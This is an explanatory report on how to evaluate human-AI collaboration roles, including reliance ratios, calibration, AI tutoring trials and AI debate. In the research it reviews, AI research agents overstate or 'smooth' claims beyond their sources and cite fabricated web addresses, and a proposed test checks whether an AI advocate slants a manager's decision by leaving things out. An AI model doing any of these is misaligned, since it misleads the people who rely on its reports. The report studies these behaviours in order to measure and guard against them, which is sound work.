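Suppose the factory's engineers list ten possible causes of the rise in defects, including the supplier's parts, the camera, damage in transport and a worn machine. Two similar analysts, each with a different Guide, start with the question "Why did defects go up?" Guide A mostly suggests ways to examine deliveries, while Guide B suggests a wider range of causes, several of which its analyst ignores.

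| | Guide A | Guide B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 6 of 8 (75%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Listed causes among all suggestions | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Listed causes among accepted suggestions | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Raises the camera | No | Yes |
| Analyst's final question | Which of the new supplier's deliveries are worst? | How much of the rise comes from the parts, and how much from the camera? |

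Guide B did better at exploration. Both analysts ended with a sharper question, but only answering the second analyst's question could reveal that the camera caused much of the rise. The first analyst could answer hers correctly and still be wrong about why the rate went up.

Guide B's lead is smaller than the coverage of its suggestions implies, because its analyst took up only three causes. The evaluator should ask her about the other four. If she rejected the worn machine as a cause because engineers had serviced it the day before, she used the suggestion well without accepting it. If she never read that far, Guide B should have shown her fewer suggestions or put them in a better order.

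Guide A would be better if the factory already had good evidence against the supplier and needed to know which deliveries to send back. Its narrow suggestions would then save time, and its high acceptance rate would be a more reasonable sign of success. But an analyst in that position already knows what she is looking for, so she needs evidence from the AI more than ideas.

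## Success when an AI supplies evidence to an investigator

Suppose the factory's analyst now wants to know how much of the rise in defects comes from the parts and how much from the camera. Because she has a specific question, she is an Investigator, a role that Wenskovitch and colleagues describe as seeking answers to "known unknowns". In the Investigator-Informant pair, the AI gathers evidence, draws conclusions from it and states how sure it is, and the person decides what to believe.

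Dasgupta and colleagues want the Informant to show its data, its inferences, and other possible interpretations. A good Informant therefore supports each claim with evidence, draws inferences that follow, discloses rival explanations, and is as confident as its accuracy justifies. A good Investigator accepts the sound parts of the answer and catches the rest. The evaluator should score the two separately, because a careful Investigator can get good results from a poor Informant, and a careless one can waste a good Informant's work.

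Step-by-step soundness checks already cover the inferences. To score how well the AI discloses alternatives, the factory's engineers could list the explanations that fit the same evidence, and the evaluator could count how many the AI mentions. An answer that blames the supplier because of the dates should also mention the camera.

### Whether the sources support the claims

Two common measures are citation recall, which falls as more factual claims lack a source, and citation precision, which is the share of cited sources that are relevant to the claims they are cited for. Suppose the AI makes ten factual claims and gives one source for each of eight, and six of those sources are relevant. Then 80% of the claims have a source and precision is 75%, but only 60% of the claims have a relevant source.

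A relevant source may still not establish the claim. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the instructions for judging precision accept a passage that supports some key points of a statement. If the factory's AI writes that the new supplier's parts arrived on Monday and caused the rise, and cites the delivery log, the citation would pass because the log supports the date, even though it contains no evidence about the cause.

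*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures how often AI research agents "smooth" a claim, meaning they make it stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts the claim. An LLM judge then rates the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Across seven systems and four sets of research questions, at least 22% of claims scored 3 or more in every case. The figure was about 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and between 85% and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

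Evaluators should also check that the sources exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which sources supported 78% to 94% of the claims attached to them. That benchmark assumed that every cited page existed, but the 2026 study found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

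An AI is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are right. To measure calibration error, an evaluator sorts claims into bands by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its band. Suppose the AI makes 60 claims at 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 claims at 60%, of which 24 are right. The first gap is 10 percentage points and the second is zero, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

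Current models can still be badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence in its answers but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. Calibration should be measured separately from accuracy, since the most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

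Calibration also differs from the ability to rank claims by how likely they are to be right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical conjectures and compared the answers with its results. The average stated chance was 62%, but the model resolved only nine, or 10%. Even so, when a conjecture it resolved was paired with one it didn't, the resolved one had the higher stated chance about 71% of the time. A model that gave every conjecture a 10% chance would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its ratings wouldn't have helped anyone choose which conjectures to pursue.

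### The two reliance ratios

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure it by having people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. They calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer.
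- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person keeps their own answer.

Suppose an analyst answers 200 yes-or-no questions. In 40 cases her first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and she switches in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 30/40 = 0.75. In 20 cases her first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 8, so her relative self-reliance (RSR) is 8/20 = 0.40. The other 140 cases, where she and the AI agree from the start, don't count towards either ratio because nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

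She accepts the AI's answer only somewhat more often when it is right (75% of those disagreements) than when it is wrong (60%). She ends up right in 38 of the 60 disagreements, up from 20, but she would have been right in 40 if she had always accepted the AI's answer. Most of her improvement comes from deferring to an AI that is usually right when they disagree.

The same comparison changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was wrong half of the time. One group also saw which words had influenced the AI. RAIR was 30% without these explanations and 39% with them, a difference of borderline significance, while RSR barely changed (72% and 69%). People without explanations therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, and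 mostly kept their first answers. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

RSR is often imprecise because it depends on cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, which are rare if the AI is good. With only 20 such cases, an RSR of 0.40 has a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.6. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) identifies the ratios as only one of three main approaches and finds limited research on how valid these approaches are across fields.

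### Applying the ratios to single inferences

An evaluator can calculate the same ratios for each inference in an answer. Suppose dropping the supplier is the right decision, and the analyst answers these questions before and after reading the AI's report:

| Question | Analyst before | AI | Correct | Analyst after | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the new camera raise the reported rate? | Yes | No | Yes | No | RSR, as a failure |
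| Did transport damage the parts? | Yes | No | No | No | RAIR, as a success |
| Should the plant drop the supplier? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |

Ratios based on final answers would leave this case out because the AI and the analyst agreed about the supplier. The inference ratios show that the AI talked the analyst out of a correct belief about the camera. Such errors may be especially easy to miss, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less.

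The evaluator needs to know what the analyst believed before she read the AI's report. If she says only afterwards that the camera made no difference, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI misled her or she already believed it. To know what to ask, the evaluator needs to generate the report first, turn its inferences into neutral questions, and have the analyst answer them before she sees it. She should be able to answer "I don't know", and the evaluator should count those cases separately because she has no belief to give up.

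Asking the investigator questions before she sees the AI's report may also change her reasoning, as a form with a box for each element can. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is a known technique for reducing overreliance, so the measured ratios may be better than in ordinary use. The evaluator could give some participants the report without the earlier questions and compare how many in each group end up with the wrong belief.

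These ratios need a correct answer for each inference, so they can't cover value judgements. Inferences from the same report tend to be right or wrong together, which makes 60 inferences from ten reports weaker evidence than 60 from 60 different reports.

### What people do when they see more

Three recent experiments measured whether extra information helps people separate right advice from wrong. None of them recorded people's own answers to every question before showing the advice, so they measured how often people accepted advice rather than relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

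In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with an AI's answers, and varied whether the answers came with explanations and links to sources. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave difficult science and mathematics problems to groups of 25 high school graduates.

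| Study | What people also saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Sources | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | An explanation | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Separate assessments | 70% → 75% | 58% → 64% |
| Mishra and colleagues | An explanation | 70% → 75% | 60% → 62% |
| Palod and colleagues | The reasoning trace | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% |
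| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% |

Only sources and two-sided arguments improved both figures. The evidence for sources is stronger, because the groups in Palod and colleagues' study were so small that a drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers, but in their figures, traces increased acceptance only of correct answers.

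The car study shows that detail can mislead people. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time, whether or not its two assessments agreed. When people could see that the assessments agreed, they overrode wrong advice in 25% of cases, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the verdict. Seeing that the assessments disagreed made almost no difference. An Informant that lists several sources that agree could have a similar effect, even if the sources all share a flaw.

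Sources may help partly because people can check them. In the study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, when the AI was wrong, people who clicked on a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't click. This may be because more careful people click more. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which an evaluator can't assume elsewhere. When the AI was wrong, sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers, from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7.

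Putting the evidence on the same screen makes people much more likely to read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Two evidence documents were a click away on the same page, and 64% of people opened both for every claim. People used 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of incorrect ones. Everyone had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much it helped. Explanations didn't change how often people used the verdicts, but they reduced reading. Of the people without an explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

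Showing an AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. Warren and colleagues balanced the AI's stated certainty across correct and incorrect verdicts, and people still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 400 people in which Bo and colleagues tested highlighting uncertain words, adding a disclaimer and giving answers that only implied a conclusion. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

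People's opinions of a display are a poor guide to its effect. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested reasoning steps that had been rewritten to be easier to check. The 80 participants thought the rewritten steps were more useful, but their judgements weren't more accurate. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches an AI's claims to evidence. The interface lowered people's trust in the AI but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it.

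### Grading the evidence in medicine

Clinical studies of AI mostly grade answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 studies, over 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. The 2026 study also had physicians grade the evidence. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer. They could then change their own answers.

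Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. RAIR and RSR were both about 64% to 65%, but they varied greatly with whether a physician thought that any passage supported the AI:

| | No passage seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| RSR | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a passage seemed to physicians to support the AI's answer, they switched to that answer in 77% of cases where it was right and 65% of cases where it was wrong. Their judgement of the evidence strongly predicted whether they would switch, but did little to protect them from wrong answers that appeared to have support. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems could indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

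The RSR figures come from only 48 decisions, and the physicians judged the passages after seeing the AI's answer. Some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. An experiment that randomly varied the quality of the evidence would show whether the passages themselves help persuade physicians that the answer is right.

### The cost of checking

One objection is that checking every step can take longer than doing the work. An analyst who spends three minutes checking each of the 20 claims in an AI's report needs an hour, when she might have answered the question herself in 45 minutes. In the study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people who clicked on sources spent about twice as long on each question as those who didn't (2.1 minutes against 1.1), and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked at all. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization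 of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) also found that users seldom checked references. They checked most on ChatGPT, where they clicked about 12% of the time.

The analyst can limit checks to steps that are likely to be wrong and would matter if they were. In terms of time, a check is worth making if the chance of an error, times the chance that the check finds it, times the hours the error would waste, exceeds the hours the check takes. Suppose the claim about the camera has a 30% chance of being wrong, a mistake would waste 40 hours, and a four-hour test would catch it 90% of the time. The test saves 0.3 × 0.9 × 40 = 10.8 hours on average, which is more than the four it takes. If a delivery date has a 1% chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste two hours, an equally reliable check saves about one minute on average, so it isn't worth making if it takes five minutes.

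The chance of an error is hard to estimate. An AI's confidence can help even if it is badly calibrated. In the study of mathematical conjectures, the 26 conjectures that the model rated at 70% or higher included six of the nine it resolved. This is evidence that people can use confidence to direct their effort, but it doesn't show that they will catch more mistakes if they use it to choose what to check. Choosing checks by confidence also won't work with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more.

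An investigator can also use past errors to decide what to check. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a method that samples sentences from each AI agent in a multi-agent research system and measures how often that agent makes citation mistakes. If most of the errors came from the agent that writes the summary, the investigator could focus on comparing the summary with its sources.

Both approaches can miss a new kind of mistake that the AI makes confidently, so the analyst should also check a few randomly chosen claims that seem safe. Neither approach will flag the AI's unstated assumptions, because these have no confidence score or citation to check. To find them, she has to ask what else could explain the evidence.

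## Success when people and AI teach each other

Suppose the factory's AI still counts every part the camera flags as a defect, and the analyst wants to correct it. She is the Teacher and the AI is the Student, but the roles reverse if the AI tutors her. In either case, a right answer immediately after the lesson is weak evidence of learning. An AI may apply a correction only to the case being discussed, and a person who solves a problem with an AI's help may fail at the same problem the next day.

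### A test set for one correction

When a person teaches an AI, the intended concept or assumption should change, the change should carry over to new cases, and nothing else should break. The teacher should also be able to see what the AI has learned.

Take the correction "your concept of a defect is too broad". Suppose the new camera flags harmless marks, such as oil smudges, as well as bad parts. The analyst shows the AI the record of a smudged part whose dimensions are within the design limits, and explains that it isn't a defect. An evaluator gives the AI 71 inspection records before and after this lesson, each with the camera's result and the part's measurements:

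| Parts in the test | Correct label | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smudged part from the lesson | Not a defect | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Flagged for other harmless marks | Not a defect | 2 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Flagged and out of tolerance | Defect | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Not flagged and within tolerance | Not a defect | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Out of tolerance, but missed by the camera | Defect | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

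The correction carried over well to other harmless marks. But the AI now also accepts six bad parts, all of them smudged. The total score doesn't show these errors, because it rises from 42 to 53 out of 71.

On the production line, the lesson would make the AI worse. If 80 of every 100 flagged parts are bad and the other 20 have only harmless marks, the AI would misjudge 18 of the 100 before the correction and 27 after it (3 harmless parts and 24 bad ones).

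The last row shows that the AI's old concept was not only too broad but also left out bad parts that the camera missed. An AI that had learned the analyst's concept, a part out of tolerance, would get these right, but this one seems to have learned to ignore smudges instead.

Twenty cases are too few to rule out damage. Even if the AI had made no mistakes on the 20 bad parts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 cases without a failure. The evaluator also has to separate damage from intended effects. For example, the AI's estimate of the defect rate should fall once it stops counting smudges as defects.

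The delayed check comes two weeks later, in a new conversation, with 20 new harmless marks. Suppose the AI gets 8 right. It has then kept 40% of its earlier improvement, or 6 of 15 cases. Unlike a person who forgets a lesson, an AI may lose it because the correction existed only in the old conversation, and nobody saved it to the AI's memory or used it in training. Because a model's answers can change from one run to the next, the evaluator should also run the whole test on a copy of the AI that never received the correction, which is a better control than a study of a human learner can have.

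Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that an interface could show the teacher how the AI's decision boundaries have moved, or summarise what the AI has learned. They warn that people who can't see any effect from their teaching may become frustrated and lose trust. But a summary can be wrong. If the AI reports that it now counts only parts out of tolerance, the analyst will expect correct answers on all 71 records and be wrong about 18 of them. The evaluator can measure how the summary affects her expectations by asking her to predict the AI's answers to new cases with and without it.

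### What different kinds of feedback tell the learner

A thumbs down says very little about what to change. If any of the eight Elements of Thought could be at fault, alone or in combination, there are 255 possibilities, and the user may only have disliked the length. Element-referenced feedback removes most of them:

| Feedback | What the AI can learn |
|---|---|
| Thumbs down | Something about the answer was unwelcome |
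| Thumbs up | The answer was welcome, perhaps including its bad argument |
| "This smudged part is fine" | One correct case, from which it has to guess the rule |
| "Your concept of a defect is too broad" | Which concept to change, and in which direction |
| "You are assuming that the reported rate is independent of the camera" | Which assumption to drop |

More specific feedback depends more on the teacher diagnosing the error correctly. An analyst who blames the wrong element could do more harm than one who only clicks thumbs down. A correction with an example is probably safer than a correction or an example alone, because the example limits how far the AI can misread the rule.

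The evidence on such feedback comes from work done for other purposes. One example for AI learners is the reward model that Gan and colleagues trained only on final answers. It was good at picking answers but poor at locating mistakes.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. When a student's answer to a diagnostic question revealed a misconception, the student entered a text chat with either a human tutor or an AI whose messages a human tutor checked before they were sent. According to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), students corrected their misconceptions over 90% of the time after either kind of tutoring, compared with 65% after a pre-written reply. A chat also gives students more time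 and more attempts, so targeted wording may explain only part of the gap.

The trial also tested whether learning carried over to later topics. Students solved new problems on those topics 66.2% of the time after supervised AI tutoring and 60.7% after human tutoring. Solving a new problem is a better sign of learning than correcting an answer, but the trial was small and exploratory.

The immediate benefit of a correction can fade. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found that AI help after a mistake in a mathematics exercise made students more likely to get the next attempt right. On a delayed test, the most encouraging gains were only marginally significant and were concentrated on material the students had practised.

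### Alignment Games

Sometimes the teacher can't say which part of a concept is wrong. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) offers a vocabulary for identifying it. In the paper's main example, someone asks an AI to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The AI adds cartoons and bright colours, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. Replying "make it less childish" might fix one feature, miss the real difference, or spoil something that was already fine.

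They call each party's working interpretation of a concept its situated conceptual frame. A frame contains:

- the attributes that count, with their possible and preferred values
- relations between attributes, and constraints on how they can combine
- what the party is trying to optimise, and how important each attribute is
- the broader framing, such as treating the poster as a museum display instead of a party invitation.

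For "defect", the analyst and the AI might share the attributes of dimensions, surface marks and camera flags but give them different importance. Or the AI might leave out dimensions altogether. These are different faults, and they need different repairs. Subramonyam and colleagues list 34 kinds of "move" that could reveal or fix such a difference, and sort them by where they act:

| Place | What the move changes | A move in the factory |
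|---|---|---|
| Situation | The information behind the interpretation | Give the AI the design limits |
| Process | How the AI forms the interpretation | "Imagine fitting this part into the customer's machine" |
| Frame | The interpretation itself | "Surface marks don't count" |

The frame-level move is the most direct, but it could easily lead the AI to excuse bad parts that have smudges, as it did in the test set. Subramonyam and colleagues call unnecessary changes to things that were already satisfactory "collateral change", and we can measure it with the cases that should stay the same. The process-level move might suit an analyst who can recognise a bad part but can't state a rule.

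An alignment game is a series of such moves. One party notices signs of a mismatch and makes a move, the other responds, and both check whether the difference still matters. The game ends when the remaining difference is harmless for the task, or when they give up. This stopping rule is sensible because a small disagreement about a safety requirement can matter more than large differences in background associations. It also avoids the main fault of an average overlap score, which is that it weights both kinds of difference equally.

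The framework has no experimental support yet. Subramonyam and colleagues built it from the research literature and from reported problems with existing interfaces, over more than 200 hours of discussion between the first and last authors. Their three worked examples reinterpret such problems. In one, teachers used a quiz generator that had difficulty identifying the important parts of a textbook passage. The proposed game would let a teacher see what the AI treats as signs of importance, remove the irrelevant ones and give more weight to causes. This fix is plausible, but they didn't test whether it would improve the questions.

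They also do not claim that a displayed frame shows what happens inside the model. The analyst could edit the AI's stated definition of "defect" on the screen without changing its judgements, so she would still need the 71 records.

### When the AI is the tutor

A Tutor succeeds if the learner can later do more without help. Performance during the lesson can be misleading, as *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) notes in describing an experiment by Bastani and colleagues. High school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in trials with 1,222 people. Participants who had used AI also persisted less once it was gone.

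However, restricting access to AI doesn't always help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested 334 university students preparing for an exam. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are), and unrestricted access worked better than a version that made students read on their own first.

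Three larger trials from 2026 took place in ordinary classes. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) tested mathematics lessons with Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the practice website Khan Academy, in remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) tested an optional study assistant at the University of Maryland.

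| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 students in 48 classrooms | Students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Use of the AI | 69% reached 12 hours | 96% tried it, but most used it little | About 15% tried it |
| Outcome | Independently written test | District's benchmark test | Final course grades |
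| Effect | +0.258 SD | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD between sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers introduced the topic, had pairs of students work with Gemini, led a discussion and summed up. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. The effect would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, so the true gain could be tiny or very large. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 students in its balanced panel, about a fifth fewer than enrolled, which adds some uncertainty.

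Stronger students gained more, with the effect rising by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of prior skill. If the average student gained 0.258 SD, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD, and one who started one standard deviation above would have gained about 0.45 SD.

The trial compared a whole package with standard lessons, so it can't show how much Gemini contributed. Pair work and a clear lesson structure might have helped without any AI, and the LearnLM Team describes teachers as essential to the result.

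The Tennessee trial gives more evidence about the tutor's own contribution, which appears to have been small. Oreopoulos and Low report gains close to those that other research predicts for Khan Academy practice without AI. The median student messaged Khanmigo on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step. The rest were mostly short answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts.

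The Maryland result is the hardest to explain. A conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, estimates the effect across all courses at −0.29 SD, which is not significant at the 5% level. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that hardly anyone used the assistant and that only two instructors had its tutoring mode on at the end of the term. He argues that such a large effect from so little use isn't believable.

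Some arithmetic supports him. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports a loss of 4.12 points out of 100 in the same-course sections. If about 15% of students there used the assistant and the whole loss came from them, each would have lost about 28 points, even though about 40% of users opened it for only one session.

Something other than the assistant must explain most of the difference. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests that offering the assistant may have led students to think AI was acceptable and turn to other AI tools. With only 30 instructors, chance differences between them are also a plausible explanation. Either way, the trial is poor evidence about AI tutoring.

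### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is how much tutoring took place. Students in Sierra Leone worked with the AI as part of the lesson, while those in Tennessee and Maryland had to decide to ask for help. *StudentBench* (2026) supports this explanation. It assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors on material for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study. This suggests that AI can teach about as well as a person, at least in one setting where students receive the tutoring.

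*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona study in which students who solved at least two problems a week with an AI tutor scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less. Barshay notes that the more frequent users may have been more motivated, so comparing heavy and light users can't show whether the tutor caused the difference.

The comparison groups and the outcomes differed too. In Tennessee, many control students used other practice software, which makes a large gain harder to achieve than it would be against ordinary lessons alone. In Maryland, the outcome was course grades, which depend on each instructor's assignments and grading as well as on what students know.

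Design probably matters as well. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build AI tools for their own courses, in a study of 7,200 students. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). The researchers credit the instructors' control over the design. But Maryland's instructors could also choose the course materials and the tutoring mode, so control alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Most instructors in the 19-university trial made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they saw an answer, which may have helped. The trial was too small to compare designs, so this remains a guess.

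### Testing which concept changed

None of these effects shows which concept or assumption a student changed. A test score adds up answers on many topics, and a student can raise it by dropping a misconception, memorising a procedure or making fewer slips. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs questions whose wrong answers each correspond to a particular mistake.

Suppose the AI teaches 40 factory engineers that a reported rate depends on how many cases an inspection catches. The test moves the idea to a new setting. A clinic buys a more sensitive test, its recorded infection rate doubles, and the engineers say what happened to the true rate. They answer without the AI, before and after the lesson:

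| Answer | What it reveals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doubled | Treats the reported rate as the true rate | 24 | 6 |
| Nobody can tell without knowing what the old test missed | Understands the concept | 12 | 20 |
| It stayed the same | Assumes that better detection explains everything | 4 | 14 |

A test score would rise from 30% to 50%, but the separate answers show that the Tutor nearly eliminated the original misconception and left many engineers with a new one. In the factory, these engineers would be too quick to blame the camera instead of the supplier. The Tutor's next lesson should therefore cover cases where the true rate also rose.

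The full test needs the same groups of questions as the test of the AI's concept of a defect: the case from the lesson, near variants, cases where the old way of thinking was right, and a delayed check. In the third group, for instance, a factory's inspection has stayed the same and its reported defect rate has doubled over thousands of parts, so the engineers should still conclude that defects probably rose. A tutor that teaches them to doubt every reported rate would fail this part of the test.

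Asking for a short reason with each answer helps catch lucky guesses. An engineer may also work out the concept by puzzling over the clinic question, without the AI's help. A comparison group should therefore take the same tests without the lesson. The before and after versions should use different settings, and half of each group should take them in the opposite order.

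## Success when an AI argues before a human judge

In the Judge-Advocate pair, a person makes the decision while the AI sets out evidence, trade-offs and alternatives. For example, a plant manager might decide whether to drop a new supplier, and would have to answer for the result if customers received bad parts or none. Dasgupta and colleagues want the Judge to "deliberate rather than defer" and to treat the AI's output as one input among many. Part of the reason is accountability. Wenskovitch and colleagues warn that when people lose their sense of control to a machine, it becomes harder to say who is responsible.

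### Balanced and partisan advocates

An AI advocate can be balanced or partisan. A balanced advocate, the kind Dasgupta and colleagues have in mind, lays out every side and leaves the decision to the person. A partisan advocate argues for one answer, as a lawyer does.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes balanced advocacy in medicine, which it calls "evaluative AI". Given a skin lesion, the system filters out unlikely conditions and lists the plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, with evidence for and against each. Weighing this evidence takes the doctor more effort than reading a single recommendation, and some doctors may prefer the recommendation.

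The best-known use of partisan advocates is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. The proposal relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

Persuading the Judge counts as success for a partisan advocate but as failure for a balanced one. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) sets especially strict rules for an AI that helps people reflect before a group discussion. The AI must not argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise a participant's stance, or try to make anyone's views less extreme.

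An AI could follow all of these rules and still steer people by leaving things out. Researchers can test for this by telling the AI, in half of its sessions, that the purchasing department wants to keep the supplier. If managers who read the AI's output from those sessions keep the supplier more often, the AI has slanted it in that direction. This is a better test than checking whether managers changed their minds, because good evidence should change minds too.

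| Party | Aim | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Decide correctly, where there is a correct answer | Accuracy, compared with judging alone |
| Judge | Be suitably confident | Gap between stated confidence and results |
| Judge | Give reasons | Blind ratings of the written reasons and of the best argument the Judge can state against the decision |
| Judge | Not merely defer | How much more often the Judge follows the AI when it is right than when it is wrong |
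| Balanced advocate | Present what matters on every side | Share of an expert list that it covers, counted separately for each option |
| Partisan advocate | Make an honest case | Share of its claims that the records support, and of its opponent's sound points that it concedes |

In a debate, the opponent should supply most of the considerations against a partisan advocate's case, so the evaluator can score coverage across the whole transcript. A partisan advocate arguing alone should lose marks for omitting those considerations. If the factory's AI argues alone for dropping the supplier, it has no incentive to mention the new camera. An opponent would have that incentive, but two copies of the same model might both overlook the camera.

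### The first experiments with AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they couldn't read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, argued for opposing answers over three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations came from the text. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half of the time.

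Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who had no help. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with each other and explained their verdicts best, so untrained judges might do worse.

Judges were right more often when they were more confident. In debates they read without asking questions, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, the less confident verdicts were right about 77% of the time.

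Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and choosing the most convincing. When the judge was an AI, its verdicts became more accurate as debaters got more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. So persuasive skill seems to help a judge only when both sides have it.

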